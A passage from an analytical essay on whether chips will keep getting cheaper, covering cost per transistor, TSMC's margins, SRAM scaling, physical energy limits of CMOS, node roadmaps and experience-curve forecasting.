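Eben Upton, a founder of the low-cost computer maker Raspberry Pi, also said in 2019 that 28nm had the lowest cost per transistor and would probably remain the cheapest node by that measure for the foreseeable future. The Raspberry Pi 5 nevertheless moved to a smaller node.

Published wafer prices suggest that the cost per transistor has kept falling, but more slowly. HWCooling lists $3,000 for a 28nm wafer in 2014 and $16,000 for a 5nm wafer in 2020, 5.3 times as much. Nvidia's GM200 graphics chip, made at 28nm, has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm². Its AD102, made on a 5nm-class process, has 76 billion on 608 mm², about 9.4 times the density. Before accounting for yield, the cost per transistor therefore fell by 43%. At the old rate of a 30% fall with each doubling of density, it would have fallen by about two-thirds.

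Shah's graph gives costs relative to 28nm rather than in dollars, so it is hard to tell whether he assumed higher wafer prices, lower yields or smaller density gains. The age of each process also matters, because a node that has just entered production is at a disadvantage against a mature 28nm line with few defects. The new node's yield will probably improve.

SemiAnalysis also found that the cost per transistor fell slightly from 5nm to 3nm. In the best case, density rose by 56% and wafer cost by 35%, which makes each transistor about 14% cheaper. SemiAnalysis rounds this to 15% and calls it the weakest improvement for a major process in more than 50 years. With other versions of 3nm, the cost per transistor stayed the same or rose. These results fit Bajarin's account of marginal improvement through 3nm better than the view that costs stopped falling entirely at 28nm.

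A flat cost per transistor also leaves out energy savings, which lower the cost of running a chip and can outweigh a somewhat higher purchase price.

### The factory's cost and the price it charges

So far, "cost" has meant what TSMC's customers pay. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, gives a rough idea of what it spends on production. The margin was 50.5% in the third quarter of 2014 (TSMC, 2014) and 47.6% in the same quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019). It had reached 66.4% by the third quarter of 2026, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

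Production costs took up about $50 of every $100 of TSMC's sales in 2014 and $34 in 2026. If the price of a transistor had stayed the same, the cost of making it would have fallen by about a third. These figures are only averages across the company's new and old processes, and they also depend on exchange rates and how full the factories are. TSMC cited both factors, along with cost improvements, to explain a rise in its margin in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

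Higher profits also account for much of the recent increase in wafer prices. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's average wafer price has grown by more than 15% a year since 2019; at 15%, the price rises 2.3-fold in six years. Over the same period the gross margin rose from about 48% to 62%, so production cost per wafer rose about 1.7-fold while gross profit per wafer tripled. Nearly three-quarters of the price increase went to gross profit, which also covers research and helps finance new factories. Part of the price increase reflects a shift towards more advanced wafers.

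New nodes are less profitable at first. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, when 2nm brought in 3% of wafer revenue. In the third quarter, 2nm's share rose to 8% and the margin fell by 1.3 points, which TSMC attributed mainly to early 2nm production. If nothing else changed, the margin on 2nm was about 42%, and a 2nm wafer sold for $30,000 cost around $17,000 to make. This crude estimate suggests that an early 2nm transistor may cost the factory considerably more than a 3nm one, even if the customer pays the same for both.

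TSMC can earn these margins because it has little competition. 董 cites an estimate that TSMC took about 73% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in early 2026, against 7% for Samsung. A stronger rival could therefore lower the price of transistors without any improvement in manufacturing. Samsung is trying to raise the yield of its second-generation 2nm process above 70%, and 金融界 reports that some TSMC customers have begun looking for other suppliers. In 2026, however, demand was strong enough for Samsung to raise its prices.

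### Why on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Chips keep the data they use most often in static random-access memory (SRAM), beside the arithmetic units. SRAM is faster than the DRAM in separate memory chips but takes far more area per bit. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, four of which form a loop that holds a 0 or a 1 as long as the power is on.

The two halves of this loop have to match closely. Random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink, and a large chip has hundreds of millions of cells, so even rare mismatches cause failures. Logic circuits tolerate these differences better. Designers have also made logic denser by packing circuits more tightly and using fewer fins, the raised strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor and a very tight layout, so these methods could not shrink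 them much further.

SemiAnalysis reports that an SRAM cell in N3E is the same size as in TSMC's 5nm processes. The 2nm node improves SRAM density again, but by less than 20%. For a chip with both logic and memory, the new area is:

**New area ÷ old area = (logic share ÷ logic density gain) + (memory share ÷ memory density gain)**

On SemiAnalysis' best-case figures, moving a 5nm chip that is half logic and half SRAM by area to N3E would make it 11% more expensive. The logic shrinks by a factor of 1.56 and the SRAM does not shrink, so the chip keeps 0.5 ÷ 1.56 + 0.5, or 82%, of its area, but each mm² costs 35% more. A chip made only of logic would become 14% cheaper. The move saves money only if SRAM takes up less than about 28% of the original chip.

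Designers can split a chip into smaller dies, or chiplets, and make the memory on an older node, so that they don't pay for advanced silicon where it doesn't help. AMD and Intel already combine dies from different processes in their processors. But Tom's Hardware notes that chiplets tend to use more power and are hard to integrate, and that the advanced packaging that joins them is expensive and in short supply.

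### Cheaper computation without cheaper transistors

Silicon is a small part of the price of an AI chip. At $16,000 per wafer and the 45% yield from the earlier example, the silicon for a working 800 mm² chip costs about $560. That is 2% of the $26,000 that Epoch assumes for an H100 in 2025. A change in wafer prices therefore need not change the price of computation by a similar proportion.

Between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, 16-bit computation per dollar rose 24-fold, mostly because each transistor performs more operations per second. The P100 has about 15 billion transistors and the GB300's processor has 208 billion, nearly 14 times as many for 5.5 times the price. Transistors per dollar therefore rose only about 2.5-fold, while operations per second per transistor rose almost tenfold. If transistors stop getting cheaper, further gains will depend on designers getting still more operations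 per second from each one, or on reductions in the other parts of a chip's price.

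## How much further transistors and their energy use can shrink

Even if transistors stop getting cheaper, smaller ones are still useful if they take less energy to switch, because a chip can then perform more operations within the same power limit. Size and energy use both have physical limits, and size is much closer to its limit. Industry roadmaps show the spacing between transistors barely changing after about 2030. The energy per operation could perhaps still fall about 70-fold, but much of that depends on lower voltages and shorter wires than the industry expects.

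### Leakage in very short transistors

When a transistor is off, a barrier in its channel, the sliver of silicon next to the gate, holds back electrons. In a very short channel, the terminals at the two ends are so close that their electric fields lower this barrier, and more electrons leak over it. Once the barrier is only a few nanometres long, electrons also pass through it, a quantum effect called tunnelling. Cooling the chip reduces leakage over the barrier but has little effect on tunnelling.

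A thinner channel leaks less because all of it is close to the gate. But there is a limit to how thin silicon can get, according to *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing technology with the large chipmakers. A channel shorter than 10 nm also has to be thinner than 10 nm, and electrons move much less easily through such thin silicon, so the transistor carries less current when it is on. Some other crystals still conduct well in layers a few atoms thick. But Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys said at a conference in late 2024 that these materials still needed work and that channels were close to the shortest they would get, according to 3D InCites' *3D Integration Themes Become a Reality at IEDM 2024* (2025).

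The distance from one gate to the next, called the gate pitch, has to leave room for a transistor's electrical contacts as well as its channel. In 2017 the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers from across the industry write, projected that channels would stop shrinking at around 12 nm and the gate pitch at 24 nm. It forecast that this kind of scaling would last until 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. Its size forecasts were too optimistic, because the gate pitch of leading processes in 2026 is still 45 to 50 nm.

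### Wires and heat

The wires that connect transistors also have to shrink. Their pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, is about 22 nm at the 2nm node. Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms* gives 18 nm for the 1nm node. A narrower wire has more resistance, so signals take longer to travel along it.

Narrower wires don't save much energy either. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compared industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 and found that the capacitance of a centimetre of wire had stayed at about 2 picofarads. Every signal has to charge that capacitance, so the energy it uses grows with the distance it travels. By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and reading one bit from DRAM takes about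 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore uses around 500 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation.

Nearly all of this energy turns into heat. The imaginary chip from the first section sheds one kilowatt from 800 mm², or 1.25 watts per mm². If two of them were stacked, twice as much heat would have to leave through the same area, and heat from one chip would have to pass through the other. imec's *20 year roadmap tearing down walls* calls this the power wall and says that getting power into a chip is becoming harder too. At the roughly 0.7 volts transistors now use, one kilowatt requires a current of about 1,400 amperes.

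### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

**E = kT ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, appears because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference doesn't affect their later results.

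Ordinary logic gates constantly erase information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the inputs can't be determined from an output of 0.

A practical switch needs more energy than Landauer's limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping a switch with an energy barrier that low. The estimates that Ho and colleagues collected for a reliable switch range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 10 to 200 times the limit. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the limit.

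Circuits that never erase information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. They would recover the energy stored in each transistor instead of releasing it as heat, but would require a very different kind of chip.

### The energy ceiling for CMOS chips

CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. It builds logic from pairs of transistors, an n-type that conducts when its gate voltage is high and a p-type that conducts when it is low. To estimate the most efficient CMOS chip anyone could build, Ho and colleagues added up two kinds of energy:

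**Energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

They gave each quantity a range of values that an extremely efficient chip might reach, assuming 4-bit arithmetic:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
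| Wire capacitance per cm | 0.2 pF | 2 pF |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch during each operation, that gives the 30 in the table. The 3,000 assumes ten times as much circuitry, most of which switches. Real chips have a lot of extra circuitry. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, compared to perhaps 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier, although many of the extra transistors serve other purposes.

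The formula omits leakage because Ho and colleagues found that it would be negligible. With an older type of transistor, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors could lose about 520 watts to leakage. The type that replaced it has a gate around three sides of a thin silicon fin, and by Ho and colleagues' figures it would cut the loss to about 0.01 watts. A chip built for speed would probably leak more than that.

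The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the ceiling could easily be as low as 10¹⁵ or as high as 2 × 10¹⁶.

To compare this with existing chips, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is then 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, roughly 200 times less. Nvidia's B200 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on about one kilowatt, which puts it about 130 times below the ceiling. If computation per watt has kept rising at the recent rate of 32 to 40% a year, the best chips of 2026 are about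 70 times below the ceiling. At the same rate, chips would reach it around 2040. A ceiling five times higher or lower would shift that date by five or six years.

The gap is wider in 4-bit arithmetic. Recent Nvidia chips gain a factor of about four to six when they switch from 16 bits to 4, far less than the factor of 16 that the square rule implies.

The result depends heavily on the voltage and the wires. Suppose the voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, wires stay 190 nm long with a capacitance of 2 picofarads per cm, and each 4-bit operation charges 300 wires, the middle of the range. The ceiling would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule. After converting to 16 bits, that is only about seven times better than the B200. The IRDS forecasts both 0.6 volts and 190 nm for 2037, so a hundredfold improvement would require chips well beyond that roadmap.

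Lower voltages are physically possible. The theoretical minimum for a working CMOS circuit is 36 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues consider that unrealistic for complex logic. One study they cite finds that total energy is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because leakage outweighs the savings below that. Cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would reduce the energy per switch about twelvefold, but the transistors would be much slower, so the buyer would need more chips to do the same work. Low voltages would therefore make more economic sense if chips became cheap compared to electricity.

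The ceiling also limits how much computation money can buy, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations at the B200's efficiency and 10²² at the estimated ceiling. The imaginary chip from the first section delivers 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar in total, so hardware prices are a much tighter constraint for now.

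### A forecast that GPU performance will level off

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast chip performance from past trends in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and started with 21 possible explanatory variables. They kept two, the number of cores (small processing units) and the process size, meaning the number in the name of the node:

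**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)**

Doubling the number of cores multiplies performance by about 1.9, while halving the process size with the same number of cores multiplies it by about 1.3. Together, the two variables explain 95% of the variation in the logarithm of performance, but the core count alone explains 94%. Smaller transistors therefore matter in this model mostly because they make room for more cores.

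Historically, core counts doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8. The forecast extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that process size would stop shrinking between about 0.7 and 3 nm, based on published estimates of how small a transistor's parts can get. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, down to a minimum of around a million per core. The researchers simulated 1,000 futures with different limits and growth rates. In the median case, shrinking ended in 2030 and the number of cores levelled off in 2033. They expected performance to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

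Some chips are already in that range. Epoch AI's hardware data lists AMD's MI325X from 2024 at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the Chinese company Biren's BR100 from 2022 at 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The MI325X joins several dies in one package, which the model doesn't account for, so this doesn't refute the forecast. But Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada from 2022 comes close with a single die, at 0.91 × 10¹⁴, so the lower end of the range looks too low for a final limit.

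Process size is a weak basis for estimating a physical limit because node names are only labels. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged this but argued that the names still tracked real dimensions closely enough. The industry now plans a 0.7nm node for 2033 and a 0.3nm node for 2038, smaller than a silicon atom if the names were lengths. Density will presumably keep rising at those nodes, although under the model shrinking would already have ended.

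The forecast is also of little use for AI, because it leaves out tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, 32-bit performance rose by 19%, from 6.7 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, while 16-bit tensor-core performance rose 2.5-fold. Nvidia chose to use its transistors for tensor-core arithmetic.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also estimate that the final generation of GPUs would deliver 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years. They appear not to have divided by the chip's price, since a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in three years. Dividing by a price of $10,000 would give a range of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

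### What the roadmaps still offer

Chipmakers still have several ways to raise density. The first, the gate-all-around transistor, is already in production at the 2nm node. Its channel consists of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, instead of three as in a fin. This gives the gate better control over the channel, so the transistor leaks less.

The second is to deliver power from the back of the chip. In most chips, power enters from the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). Moving the power lines to the back leaves more room for signal wires on the front and wastes less power on the way.

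Manufacturers could then stack the two transistors of a CMOS pair instead of placing them side by side, a design called a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Intel (2023) demonstrated one with a gate pitch of 60 nm, still wider than in current production. The lower transistor is the harder one to connect. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that the share of lower transistors that worked in the laboratory rose from 45% to 85%. Even at 85%, a circuit containing ten such transistors would fail about four times out of five.

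Imec expects CFETs to enter production around 2033. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists the dimensions planned for each node. Multiplying the gate pitch by the height of a standard cell, the basic building block of logic circuits, gives a rough measure of how much area a circuit needs:

| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (2nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
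| 2nm | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| 1.4nm | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| 1nm | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| 0.7nm | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| 0.5nm | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| 0.3nm | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Logic density would rise 3.2-fold in 12 years, or about 10% a year. At that rate it would double every seven years, compared with about every two years until 2017. The gate pitch would shrink by less than a fifth over those 12 years, so most of the gain would come from shorter cells and, from 2033, stacked transistors. On-chip memory will probably improve less than logic, as it has at recent nodes.

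Engineers can also stack complete dies, each made with the process that suits it best. The connections between stacked dies are now typically about 10 micrometres apart, and Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes a path to 0.4 micrometres. That would fit about 600 times as many connections into the same area, so data could travel directly to the die above instead of taking a longer route that uses more energy.

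Building several layers of transistors on one wafer is harder, because one bad layer can ruin the rest. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) estimates that defects per critical layer would have to fall about tenfold with each node to maintain yield, but they had been falling by 20% or less. Joining smaller chips with advanced packaging would avoid part of this problem.

### The delay of the 8nm half-pitch

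The dates in roadmaps are plans and can slip. IRDS's *Lithography* (2022) projected that the half-pitch of the finest wires, half the distance between their centres, would shrink from 12 nm in 2022 to 10 nm in 2025 and 8 nm in 2028, then stay there until at least 2037. A later edition moved the 8 nm step from 2028 to 2033 and added a step to 7 nm the following year.

Imec's plans have slipped by a similar amount. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* describes an earlier roadmap in which the 0.2nm node would arrive in 2036. The 2026 version puts it at around 2041.

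Shrinking may be reaching its practical limit, in which case these dates will keep moving. Alternatively, chipmakers may have found easier ways to raise density and not need finer wires yet. The later IRDS edition supports the second explanation, since it attributes the slower shrinking partly to better circuit layouts and advanced packaging. Similarly, chipmakers put off the difficult switch to EUV lithography for years by exposing the same layer several times with older machines.

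Both readings are probably partly right, as the alternatives appear to have reduced the slowdown without preventing it. If they had fully made up for the delay, density would still be rising at its old rate, but TSMC advertises a gain of only about 15% from 3nm to 2nm.

### How the optimism of 2021 has fared

Earlier warnings that transistors would soon stop shrinking proved wrong. In 1999 the industry's roadmap listed problems with "no known solutions" in reaching 100 nm features, yet transistor density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades. In 2021 optimists could also point out that the density of leading chips had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, with little sign of slowing.

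That trend has since broken. By late 2025 the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020, whereas a doubling every 2.5 years would have made them four times as dense. The M1 was ahead of the trend when it came out, which explains some of the shortfall. Optimists also underestimated how much on-chip memory would limit density.

Forecasters have a mixed record on DRAM. Its density kept doubling about once a decade, faster than some of them had expected, but they had also hoped that a new kind of memory would replace it. The best-known candidate, 3D XPoint, failed commercially, and the others have made little visible progress. Makers of AI chips mostly used larger stacks of ordinary DRAM instead. Having many possible replacements was less valuable than it seemed, because new memory technologies rarely succeed.

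The optimists' predictions were more accurate about progress that didn't depend on transistor density. AI chips improved much faster than their transistor density, connections between chips kept up, and companies were willing to spend far more on hardware. It is still unclear whether stacked logic can multiply density again.

Chips' energy efficiency has improved roughly as much as a moderate optimist would have predicted. One earlier forecast gave a 65% chance that chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Efficiency tripled in the four years from the A100 to the B200. At that pace, the total gain from 2020 to 2028 would be about ninefold, which is close to tenfold but far short of a hundredfold.

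## Experience curves: the formula and the evidence

Chips could also become cheaper because manufacturers get better at making them. In many industries, unit cost has fallen by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubled. This pattern, called the experience curve or Wright's law, fits past prices of transistors and memory chips well. A steady exponential decline over time fits them almost as well, but the two patterns lead to very different forecasts if production stops growing.

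### Wright's law

The law takes its name from Theodore Paul Wright, an aerospace engineer who published a study of aircraft costs in 1936. Its usual form is:

**C = a × x^(−b)**

C is the cost of the latest unit, x is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so:

**Learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)**

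With b = 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11. Each further 20% cut requires doubling the total number of units made, so costs fall more slowly unless the rate of production keeps growing.

Wright used the average cost of all units so far, not the cost of the latest one. This hardly affects the learning rate. If the average is a × x^(−b), the total is a × x^(1−b), and the latest unit costs 1 − b times the average. With b = 0.32, the latest unit costs 68% of the average, and both costs fall by 20% per doubling.

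Solar panels are the best-known example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a price of $106.09 per watt in 1976 and $0.377 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts. The price fell 281-fold over 20.9 doublings, so b is about 0.39 and the learning rate is 24%. The article gives a learning rate of 19.3% because it uses 0.31 as the exponent, but 0.31 is the fraction by which the price was higher one doubling earlier, not b.

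Early studies of aircraft suggested a learning rate of about 20%, which is still a common assumption. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think those early examples were almost certainly a biased sample. They estimated exponents for 51 products, which imply learning rates of, for example, 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar panels, 38% for DRAM and 44% for transistors.

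### Forecasting the past of 62 technologies

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, therefore tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. For each year in the data, they fitted each law to the earlier years only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

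| Law | What the logarithm of cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Exponential time trend ("Moore's law") | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative output |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative output up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual output |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual output and earlier cumulative output |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative output |

Researchers in this field use "Moore's law" for any exponential fall in cost over time, whether or not the product is a chip.

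Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by the time trend. The square root of the logarithmic error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. With base-10 logarithms, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

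Goddard's law attributes the fall in cost entirely to economies of scale, the savings from making more units per year. It did slightly worse than the others over short periods, so cumulative output seems to carry some extra information. But the difference was small, so scale probably explains a good part of what people call learning. The Nordhaus model fitted past data well but was dropped from the comparison because its forecasts were so erratic. When time and cumulative output rise together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects.

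The test also favoured Wright's law because it used the output that the industry later reached. Wright's law gives the cost at a certain level of output, so someone making a real forecast has to predict output as well, which adds another source of error.

### Error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain a forecast from a time trend should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

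**log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock**

Here μ is the average yearly change. A shock in one year shifts all later costs, so errors build up. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is:

**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend. The second term matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

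Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes and extending up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good and bad years tended to cluster. Once they allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors matched well. At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. However, their sample makes progress look more dependable than it is, because they removed 13 of the original 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

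Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For transistors, over a 38-year series, μ was −0.50, which means the cost fell by an average of 39% a year, and K was 0.24. With the correction for clustering, the forecast would be a 150-fold fall over the next ten years, with a 95% range of roughly 15-fold to 1,400-fold.

Even that wide range may have been too narrow. Based on the wafer prices discussed earlier, a transistor became only 43% cheaper between 28nm in 2014 and 5nm in 2020. Under the old trend it would have become 95% cheaper, so the shortfall is almost three standard deviations. The comparison is rough, because it compares an industry-wide price series with two particular chips. But error bars based on past fluctuations are unlikely to cover a change as fundamental as the end of cheap transistor shrinking.

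### Why a time trend fits almost as well

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that the two laws are equivalent when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output grows at a rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives:

**C = a × A^(−b) × e^(−bgt)**

Cost then falls exponentially at a rate of b × g a year, just as it would under a time trend. Conversely, if cost falls at rate m for any reason while cumulative output grows at rate g, the data will fit an experience curve with b = m/g.

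This is close to what happened with transistors. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, transistor cost fell at a rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative output grew at 0.582. The ratio of the two is 0.86, close to the directly estimated exponent of 0.85. For solar panels, the two laws implied almost identical rates of future cost decline, 0.1209 and 0.1213 a year.

Uneven production could help to separate the laws, since only Wright's law implies that cost should fall more slowly after a poor year for sales. But cumulative output contains all earlier years, so a single poor year barely shows. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing:

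**variance of cumulative growth ≈ variance of annual growth × tanh(g/2)**

The function tanh(g/2) is always below 1 and is small when growth is slow. For DRAM, the formula implies that growth in cumulative output should fluctuate 55% as much as growth in annual output, and the measured figure was 53%.

### When output stops growing

The laws give different forecasts once production growth changes. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and output grows 2.5-fold each year. Cumulative output then also grows 2.5-fold a year, so cost falls each year to 2.5^(−0.322), or about 75%, of its previous level and halves in a little over two years.

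Now suppose production stops growing and stays at the rate it has just reached:

- To halve the cost, cumulative output has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.322), or 8.6. The industry must therefore make another 7.6 times everything it has made so far.
- When output has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the current yearly rate of production equals ln 2.5, or 0.92, times everything made so far.
- Halving the cost therefore takes 7.6 ÷ 0.92, or about eight years.

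The next halving would take about 70 years. If production instead stayed at the last full year's total, which is lower because output was still rising during that year, even the first halving would take nearly 13 years.

| Years after growth stops | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 81 | 74 |
| 2 | 72 | 55 |
| 5 | 57 | 23 |
| 10 | 47 | 5 |

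After ten years the forecasts differ ninefold, even though the laws fitted the earlier data equally well. If output instead began to grow fourfold a year, Wright's law would predict the faster fall in cost, eventually reaching 36% a year, while the time trend would stay at 25%.

Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few such cases to settle the matter. They suspect that Wright's law would do better over long periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially.

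### Learning in memory-chip factories

For years, economists commonly assumed that chips had a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure to a US government calculation based on output data from a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter. The calculation compared average prices with total output, apparently for the United States alone, and didn't allow for anything else that might have changed.

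Irwin and Klenow had much better data, with quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, from chips that stored 4 kilobits to chips that stored 16 megabits. They knew the market price but not what each firm spent on production, so they inferred the cost from a standard model of competition:

**Cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ demand elasticity)**

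Irwin and Klenow used an elasticity of demand of 1.8, meaning that a 1% lower price raises sales by about 1.8%. In this model, a firm with half the market charges well above its cost. If new competitors reduce its share to 10%, the price falls by nearly a quarter even if the cost stays the same. Anyone who simply compared price and output would mistake that fall for learning. "Cost" here also reflects how each chip made now lowers the cost of later ones, so a firm may sensibly sell its first chips at a loss.

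The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% between products. Most of the learning was in improving yields. As many as 90% of the chips could be faulty when production of a new generation began, and fewer than 10% later. Going from 10% to 90% working chips cuts the cost of each working chip by 89%. After that, perfect yield could cut the remaining cost by only 10%, so better yields can't keep lowering a factory's costs for long.

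Firms also learned from one another. Averaged over the products, Irwin and Klenow's estimates give:

**Experience = own output + 0.28 × rest of the country's output + 0.32 × rest of the world's output**

A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one, and the competitor's country made little difference. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so firms learned more in total from other firms' production than from their own.

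With these weights, concentrating production in fewer firms lowers costs. If ten firms have each made one million chips and the weight for other firms' output is 0.3, each firm has the experience of 3.7 million chips. A single firm that had made all ten million would have the experience of ten million, and at a 20% learning rate its cost per chip would be 27% lower. Customers might not benefit, though, because a firm without competitors can keep the savings as profit.

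Little of this experience carried over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. One possible reason, given in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, is that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they developed it, and is effectively lost when the process moves. The same study found that the learning came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, rather than automatically from making more chips.

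### Chips, wafer area, transistors or operations

Irwin and Klenow's 20% learning rate for DRAM is far below the 38% implied by Lafond and colleagues' data. Much of the difference probably comes from the unit of output. Irwin and Klenow counted chips within one generation, while Lafond and colleagues' longer series presumably counts bits, since its price fell by 36% a year for decades. Counting bits would include the gains from storing more of them on each new generation of chip.

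The choice of unit is just as important for AI chips. Suppose that computation per dollar rises by 40% a year, so that the cost of an operation falls by 29%. Each year the industry sells 50% more chips, each with 10% more area. Density rises by 21%, and each transistor performs 25% more operations per second. Dividing the rate at which cost falls by the growth of each quantity, as in Sahal's formula, gives four different learning rates for the same history:

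| Output counted in | Growth per year | Learning rate | Long-run fall in cost per year if chip sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5-fold | 44% | towards 0% |
| Wafer area | 1.65-fold | 37% | 6% |
| Transistors | 2.0-fold | 29% | 13% |
| Operations per second | 2.5-fold | 22% | 17% |

All four curves fit the past perfectly. The last column assumes that the number of chips sold each year stops growing while each chip keeps improving as before. A forecaster who counts chips would then expect progress to almost stop, while one who counts operations would expect costs to keep falling by 17% a year.

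Counting operations is partly circular. To know how many operations per second the industry will sell, the forecaster has to predict how fast each chip will become, which is most of what the curve was supposed to forecast. The same problem appears in an identity:

**Operations per second sold = spending ÷ price per operation per second**

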